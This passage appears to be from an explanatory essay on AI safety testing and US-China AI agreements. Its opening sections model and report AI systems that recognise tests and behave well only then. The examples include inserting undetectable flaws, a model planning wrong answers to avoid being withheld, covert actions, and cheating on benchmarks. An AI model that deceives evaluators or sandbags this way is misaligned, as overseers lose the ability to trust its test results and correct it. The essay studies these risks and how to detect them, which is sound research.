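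If clues appear in nearly every test, the system misbehaves whenever it doesn't see one. With clues in 99.95% of the tests, it would have a 61% chance of passing and, if it passed, would insert a flaw in every real use. Doubling the number of tests would lower that chance to 37%.

| What a misaligned system can tell | Chance of passing | Average flaws after release | Chance that a system that passed is misaligned |
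|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it misbehaves at a fixed 1% rate | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| It always recognises a test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| It never recognises a test | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Clues in 1% of real uses, none in tests | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Clues in 90% of tests, none in real use | 37% | 100 | 27% |

A tester who can remove only some of the clues should therefore look for features of real use that the tests lack, as well as signs that a test is artificial. A few features found only in real use can do more harm than many clumsy tests.

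### Misconduct the tester can't recognise

So far the tester has noticed every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues then add a third option, "pretending", in which the system serves its own aims in a way the tester can't tell from compliance, such as by inserting a flaw too subtle for the company's reviewers to notice. Pretending is worth less to the system than inserting an open flaw but more than writing secure code, so a misaligned system never truly complies.

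Even a slight benefit from pretending can make the tests useless. Suppose a system can't recognise tests, and a subtle flaw is worth a hundredth as much to it as an open one. Pretending every time, with a subtle flaw in each of 10,000 uses, is then worth as much as 100 open flaws. Inserting open flaws at the best rate is worth only about 3.7, after allowing for the chance of failing a test. The system therefore pretends every time and passes every test.

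Honest mistakes make the tester's job harder still. If an aligned system accidentally introduced one flaw per 1,000 inputs, a company that insisted on a perfect record would reject it 63% of the time. Tolerating a few flaws would reduce these rejections, but it would also let a misaligned system insert a few and pass them off as accidents.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into their models. Adding more tests cannot make the harm as small as the company likes if the system can sometimes be sure that it is in real use, or can do harm that nobody recognises. The case of indistinguishable tests, taken alone, might suggest otherwise. The models also leave out what tests cost and how much damage each kind of flaw does.

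### Evidence that AI models notice tests

Kovařík and colleagues describe an early example. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its release, and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, reports that training reduced the model o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort relevant information. OpenAI cautioned that the models might have become better at recognising the tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written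 reasoning, and fell when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Studies in 2026 suggest that many AI models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished between the two internally. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language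 Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. The same paper cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The effect may also differ between versions of a model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

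Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in only 5% to 24% of the real cases. Surprisingly, all six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The models in the study often seem to have misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result doesn't fit the game, in which a misaligned system knows exactly what the tester wants. If a model tries to please the tester but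 guesses wrong about what the tester wants, the test result can be too pessimistic.

### Whether tests can stay realistic

Some researchers expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Kovařík and colleagues consider this view reasonable but speculative, and think the best way to settle the question is to develop the methods and see whether they work.

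One promising method has the new model continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that models then show signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from the developers' own safety tests. The model, Beam, mentioned being tested no more often than in real use, except in tests where users tried to talk it out of its safeguards.

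Making a test more realistic can also change its result. *Improving Evaluation Realism* describes tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. The earlier tests may have provoked much of the misconduct they recorded.

These findings give some support to the optimistic view, but the Beam report counts only what the model states openly, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When testers replay a real conversation, they also have to simulate the response of any tool the model uses that the original conversation didn't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in these simulated responses can reveal the test, and that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Better AI can help testers build more convincing settings,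 but it can also help the tested system recognise them as tests. Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which side will gain more.

Replays are also least useful for the situations that worry testers most, because a chance to do serious damage may be so rare in ordinary conversations that testers have to invent one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore recommends keeping conventional stress tests for rare dangers and using simulations to estimate how often more common problems will occur.

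The Volkswagen researchers avoided the problem of realism by taking their instruments onto the road. A company can likewise recheck a random sample of an AI system's real work. If a system misbehaves only in the 1% of real uses that contain a clue, no number of tests will catch it, but checking 300 real uses has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This works only for misconduct that the reviewers can recognise, and some of the harm has already happened by the time they find it. OpenAI adds that rare failures can take a long time to show up in real use, and that some are too serious to risk there.

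## Game models of AI agreements between rival states

A company can withhold an AI system that fails its tests, but a government cannot stop a rival state from releasing one, and it usually has to judge from outside what the rival is building. Game theory can help the government work out when a rival would keep an agreement to hold back on AI, and how much checking the agreement would need. The answers depend heavily on the payoffs the analyst assigns to each state.

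### Two opposite conclusions about the United States and China

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the AI race between two rival states as a series of games. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the chance to strike first. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up for both states, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI whose aims differ from its makers'.

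Repetition can make an AI agreement harder to sustain. A state that cheats today can usually expect punishment tomorrow, but a decisive breakthrough could make punishment impossible. Suppose each state gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a state that sabotages alone gets 4. After each round, there is a 75% chance of another. Cooperating throughout earns 12 on average. Sabotage earns 4 at once and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7. If there is also a probability *w* that the saboteur gains a permanent lead and gets 4 in every later round, sabotage earns 7 + 9*w* on average, which is more than 12 when *w* exceeds 5/9.

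Martin and Kelly (2026) argue the opposite, that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Their article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, appeared on the website Just Security.

A single formula can produce both results. It comes from the economist Li Gan, who studies a pause in AI development agreed between two rival powers. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a state's payoff is

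(1 − *p*)(1 + *sZ*) − cost,

where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, *Z* is what full strategic control is worth compared with everything else the state would lose, and *s* is the state's share of that control. The share is one half if both states do the same thing. If only one races, it gets all the control. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

Gan sets *Z* at 4 and the risk of catastrophe at 10% if neither state races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state. The table shows one state's payoffs under these assumptions and several alternatives.

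| Assumptions | Both restrain | Only the rival races | Only this state races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | Always race |
| Gan's figures | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Always race |
| A single racer already creates a 40% risk | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Do what the rival does |
| Control is worth 2.4 | 1.78 | 0.60 | 1.92 | 0.52 | Do the opposite of the rival |
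| Control is worth 1 | 1.15 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Always restrain |

At Gan's risk levels, a state that values control at less than 2 does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone, and one that values it at less than about 2.7 does better to wait than to race when its rival is already racing. So a state that mainly wants to survive should hold back whatever its rival does, and one that mainly wants to dominate should race. Gan says no evidence guides his choice of these values.

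If the risk from a single racer exceeds 34%, a state no longer wants to race alone, but it will still race if it expects its rival to. Wagman (2026) describes this kind of situation in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In the table's third row, a state needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival is constrained.

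Martin and Kelly (2026) may have a similar case in mind in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They go on to argue that states can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, and an agreement would hardly need inspectors if restraint were each state's best choice whatever its rival did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

When a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, the rival can try to change that with a threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI powers already face such threats. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to spy on its project, disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if that fails, perhaps bomb its data centres.

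The threat works only if the rivals notice the project and stop it in time. Suppose successful sabotage reduces a lone racer's payoff in Gan's game from 3.2 to 1.0, the payoff when both race. If sabotage succeeds with probability *d*, the expected payoff from racing is 3.2 − 2.2*d*, which is less than the 2.5 from restraint when *d* is above 32%.

The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once it discovers the project, its payoff is 0.6 if it waits and 1.0 if it sabotages the project. If sabotage could start a war that would lower its payoff by 10, a 4% chance of war cancels the 0.4 advantage. The target must also believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it holds back, or it has no reason to hold back. A state that expects sabotage anyway may prefer to strike first, which is one of the dangers in Root's games.

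Critics have questioned whether states can see enough of each other's progress. Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that satellites and chip counts can miss an advance in algorithms. It is also hard to say when a state should act. Suppose a rival moves ahead in ten steps, each adding ten percentage points to its chance of a decisive lead, and sabotage carries a 3% chance of the same war. Sabotage is worth 0.7, while waiting is still worth 0.79 after nine steps if the rival stops there. A state that judges each step separately therefore doesn't act until the rival has won.

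A red line helps only if crossing it changes what other states expect to happen next. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that develop better AI without people, and a state that started such a project would probably intend to finish it. They expect spies to provide much of the warning, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that can distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. This approach is reasonable, but it makes deterrence depend on the same kind of inspection as an agreement, and a state that could get reliable inspections by consent would have less need for the threat.

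### How long an agreement can last

Inspections also have to be quick enough for the other side to respond. Gan's main contribution is to calculate how much time that side would have and how that time shrinks. In his model, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind and progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's advances.

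If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, diffusion slows down as the gap closes. At constant speeds, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *u*)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the initial speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research. With *u* = 3.9 and δ = 0.13, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the original lag. Gan's full model also allows research to speed up over time, and he chose its settings to give the same 12 months.

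During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the gap that inspectors can see hasn't changed. The follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years.

Gan treats this catch-up time, *w* months, as the period in which the leader can still respond. Inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, so the probability that they find it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). As with sabotage, deterring the follower requires a probability of at least 32%, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

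In Gan's example, inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The rate *m* therefore can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. An agreement can meet both conditions only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Value of cooperation after inspection costs |
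|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to pay for the inspections needed at month 24. They can sustain the agreement no later than month 18.9. Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after a discovery, the limit falls to month 10.9.

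Countries that are more alike have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for any agreement at Gan's inspection cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. Countries can also gain time by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

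None of these dates comes close to the five years proposed in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. But the dates are only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate them. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race would lead to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. An agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

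Whether an agreement holds also depends on how the countries expect to divide control under it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Gan gives each country half the control. If the follower expected only 40% under the agreement but still half in a race, the catch-up time needed for the agreement to hold would rise from 6.9 to about 15.6 months, which is longer than the follower needs to catch up even at the start. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal. In this game, the threat would work by making a race less attractive to the follower. If it subtracted 1 from the follower's payoff from refusing or being caught, without affecting the leader's, the time needed would fall to about 5.8 months.

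Gan's condition also sets a low standard for success, because at the minimum detection rate a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of going undetected. He also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if a rival overtakes it during the pause. But in his calculations, a leader that resumed work on schedule would still reach the final level of capability first, so the assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

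### False alarms and blind spots

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse a country falsely. If they did, compliance would be worth less, because a country could keep its promise and still end up in a race. With a false-alarm probability of 20%, compliance is worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 32% to 45%.

False alarms also make the response less credible. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors raise an alarm about half of all cheats and 10% of compliant countries. After an alarm, the probability of cheating is only

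0.025/(0.025 + 0.095) ≈ 21%.

With Gan's payoffs, ending the agreement is better than waiting only if the state is at least 79% sure that its rival is cheating. A careful government would therefore ignore the alarm, and a rival that knew this would have less to fear from cheating. Investigating each alarm before responding would reduce the problem but use up some of the few months available.

The opposite error, missing a real programme, is less serious if the cheater can't predict what inspectors will miss. Suppose inspectors watch half of the possible routes to a secret programme and detect every programme that uses one of those routes. A country that doesn't know which routes are watched has a 50% chance of being caught, which is more than enough to deter it. That chance falls to zero if the country finds an unwatched route.

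### What inspectors could check

Under Plan A, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train large models only in audited facilities. These checks rely on chips and data centres being hard to hide in large numbers. They are much weaker against improved algorithms or training spread across many small sites.

The most detailed options for verification are in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, which covers AI development and use on thousands of advanced chips. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that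 many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need thorough testing.

Several weak checks can together catch most violations if they fail independently. Six layers that each catch a violation 20% of the time would together catch it 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% of the time. Two would catch it 36% of the time, slightly more than Gan's minimum. If whatever evades one layer evades all six, the figure stays at 20%.

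David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, contrasted China with the Soviet Union during the Cold War and said that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim is too strong if it applies to everything an agreement might cover, since chips and data centres are physical objects. But it is more plausible for the present, because the monitoring equipment that Baker and colleagues describe is largely unproven.

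Inspection can also reveal secrets that a state wants to keep. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, though he acknowledges that political scientists consider this loss of secrecy a major reason arms control is rare. If inspectors took the leader's methods home, they would speed up diffusion and leave the leader less time to respond.

### Where the diplomacy stands

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

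The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, expects the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri suggests that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

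If one government's AI system escaped its controls, that government could use the warning channel to tell its rival before the rival mistook the accident for an attack. The message would be more convincing if the rival could check it, since an attacker would also want to call its attack an accident.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

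Without monitoring, the understanding will hold only if each state would keep people in charge anyway. It would also be easy to evade, because an officer could technically comply by approving whatever the machine suggests, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

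These steps don't limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

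In Gan's model, a follower whose own research slows by a quarter takes 13.5 months to catch up instead of 12, so restrictions that slow China's research could give an agreement more time. They could also convince China that any agreement would leave it in second place. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. Having its own chips would make China's progress depend less on American export policy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
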